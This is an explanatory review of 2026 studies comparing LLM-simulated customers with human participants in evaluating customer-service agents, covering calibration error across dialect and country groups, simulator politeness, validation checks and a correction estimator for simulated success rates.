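Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited about 40 people for most of nine groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person worked through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, in five runs with GPT-4o also playing the customer, so the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was exactly 50%.

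To compare simulated and human customers, they used a calibration error,

$$E=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|,$$

where h(i) and s(i) are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and w(i) is that level's share of the conversations with people. The third column below subtracts each group's success rate from the simulated 50%.

| Participants | Success with people | Simulated rate minus human rate | Calibration error |
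|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

The simulated customer gives one success rate, which is about right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. The agent succeeded in only 33.4% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, though just 22 people took part. The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Everyone in one group was white and everyone in the other was Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The differences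 between countries were not significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and on 39.0% of those where it had succeeded with simulated customers three times in five.

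Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the simulated runs determined the difficulty levels. A task that fails all five runs usually has a true success rate above zero, so it will tend to do better in new runs. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with k successes in five runs will succeed (k + 1)/7 of the time in new runs. That is 14% for the level at 0% and 57% for the level at 60%. A perfect simulator would then have a calibration error of about 8.6, which is most of the 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The observed 30.8% and 39.0% are still far from 14% and 57%, but each comes from only three tasks.

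### A larger test with 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks, 115 from the shop and 50 from the airline. Three people attempted each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, which overestimates its success with people by 14 points.

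The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. In one return, the person typed a name and postcode and gave more details only when the agent asked. GPT-4o gave all the details in full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight.

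A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is more realistic. Four models that their developers had trained to imitate people produced success rates below the rate with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators that couldn't follow the instructions, one of which sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators trained on real conversations lower assistants' apparent performance, and takes this as a sign of greater realism.

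Simulators that acted more like people also did not necessarily produce more accurate success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by their average success over all simulators, which largely avoids the problem with the difficulty levels above. Separate groups of people differed from each other by a calibration error of 8.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error but scored only 60.3 out of 100 on their overall index of likeness to people, while GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 with a calibration error of 17.2. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study on a successor to τ-bench, likewise recommends checking success rates directly instead of assuming that a natural-sounding simulator gets them right.

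The studies agree that simulated customers are too polite and usually make the agent look better overall. They differ on how large the error is and on where it lies:

- With GPT-4o as the customer, the calibration error was 15.1 for Seshadri and colleagues' American participants and 9.6 for Zhou and colleagues'. The way of sorting tasks probably explains some of the difference. The agents and tasks also differed.
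- Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode" in general, without a separate result for hard tasks.
- Seshadri and colleagues found similar message lengths, at 13.4 words per turn for simulated customers and about 12.5 for Americans, whereas Zhou and colleagues call simulators too verbose. Both can be true if people mix very short messages with long ones.

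Telling simulators to behave more like people had mixed results in both studies. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but rose for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and city from the participant's country improved results for India but worsened them for Kenya. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29.

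The human results also only imitate real use, since all the participants were acting out a stranger's wishes. In a sample of 45 failed conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the participant alone for 62% of the failures, compared with 40% when the customer was simulated. Some participants will have misread their instructions, whereas real customers have no instructions to misread. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations that a model judged careless or out of character, which may have raised their human success rate.

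### What to check before a simulator stands for users

These results suggest five checks for a simulator whose output is supposed to describe a user population:

- Compare it with people from that population, group by group. A good match with one group of Americans did not carry over to another.
- Compare success rates on easy and hard tasks separately, with difficulty measured independently of the simulator, and use the difference between two samples of people as the yardstick.
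- Use at least two agents of different quality. In both studies people met only one agent, so neither shows whether simulators rank agents as people would. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a dataset, ConvApparel, in which people shopped for clothes with both good and bad recommenders, so researchers can see whether a simulator reacts to a bad one as people do.
- Ask people whether they got what they wanted. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successes.
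- Run the final comparison on people and tasks that played no part in adjusting the simulator.

A simulator that passes still doesn't supply the weights for different groups of users. Suppose each of a shop's customers resembled either the study's speakers of African American Vernacular English or its speakers of Standard American English. The agent's expected success rate would be 48.4% if 20% of customers were in the first group, and 43.9% if 60% were. The simulated rate is 50% in both cases, and the shares have to come from records of who the customers are.

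Zhou and colleagues suggest running simulators on everything and people on a smaller set of tasks. An evaluator can use the smaller set to correct the simulated score. If the simulated success rate over all tasks is S, and people attempt a random sample of m tasks, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=S+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_j-s_j),$$

where h(j) and s(j) are 1 or 0 for success or failure on task j with a person and with the simulator. Suppose simulated customers succeed on 75% of 1,000 tasks. On a sample of 100, they succeed on 76 and people on 62, so the estimate is 61%.

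The simulation is worth running only if simulated and human conversations give the same result on enough tasks. If the results differ on 30 of the 100 tasks, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 5.3 points, which is higher than the 4.9 points from the 100 human conversations alone. If they differ on only 16, the standard error falls to about 3.7 points.
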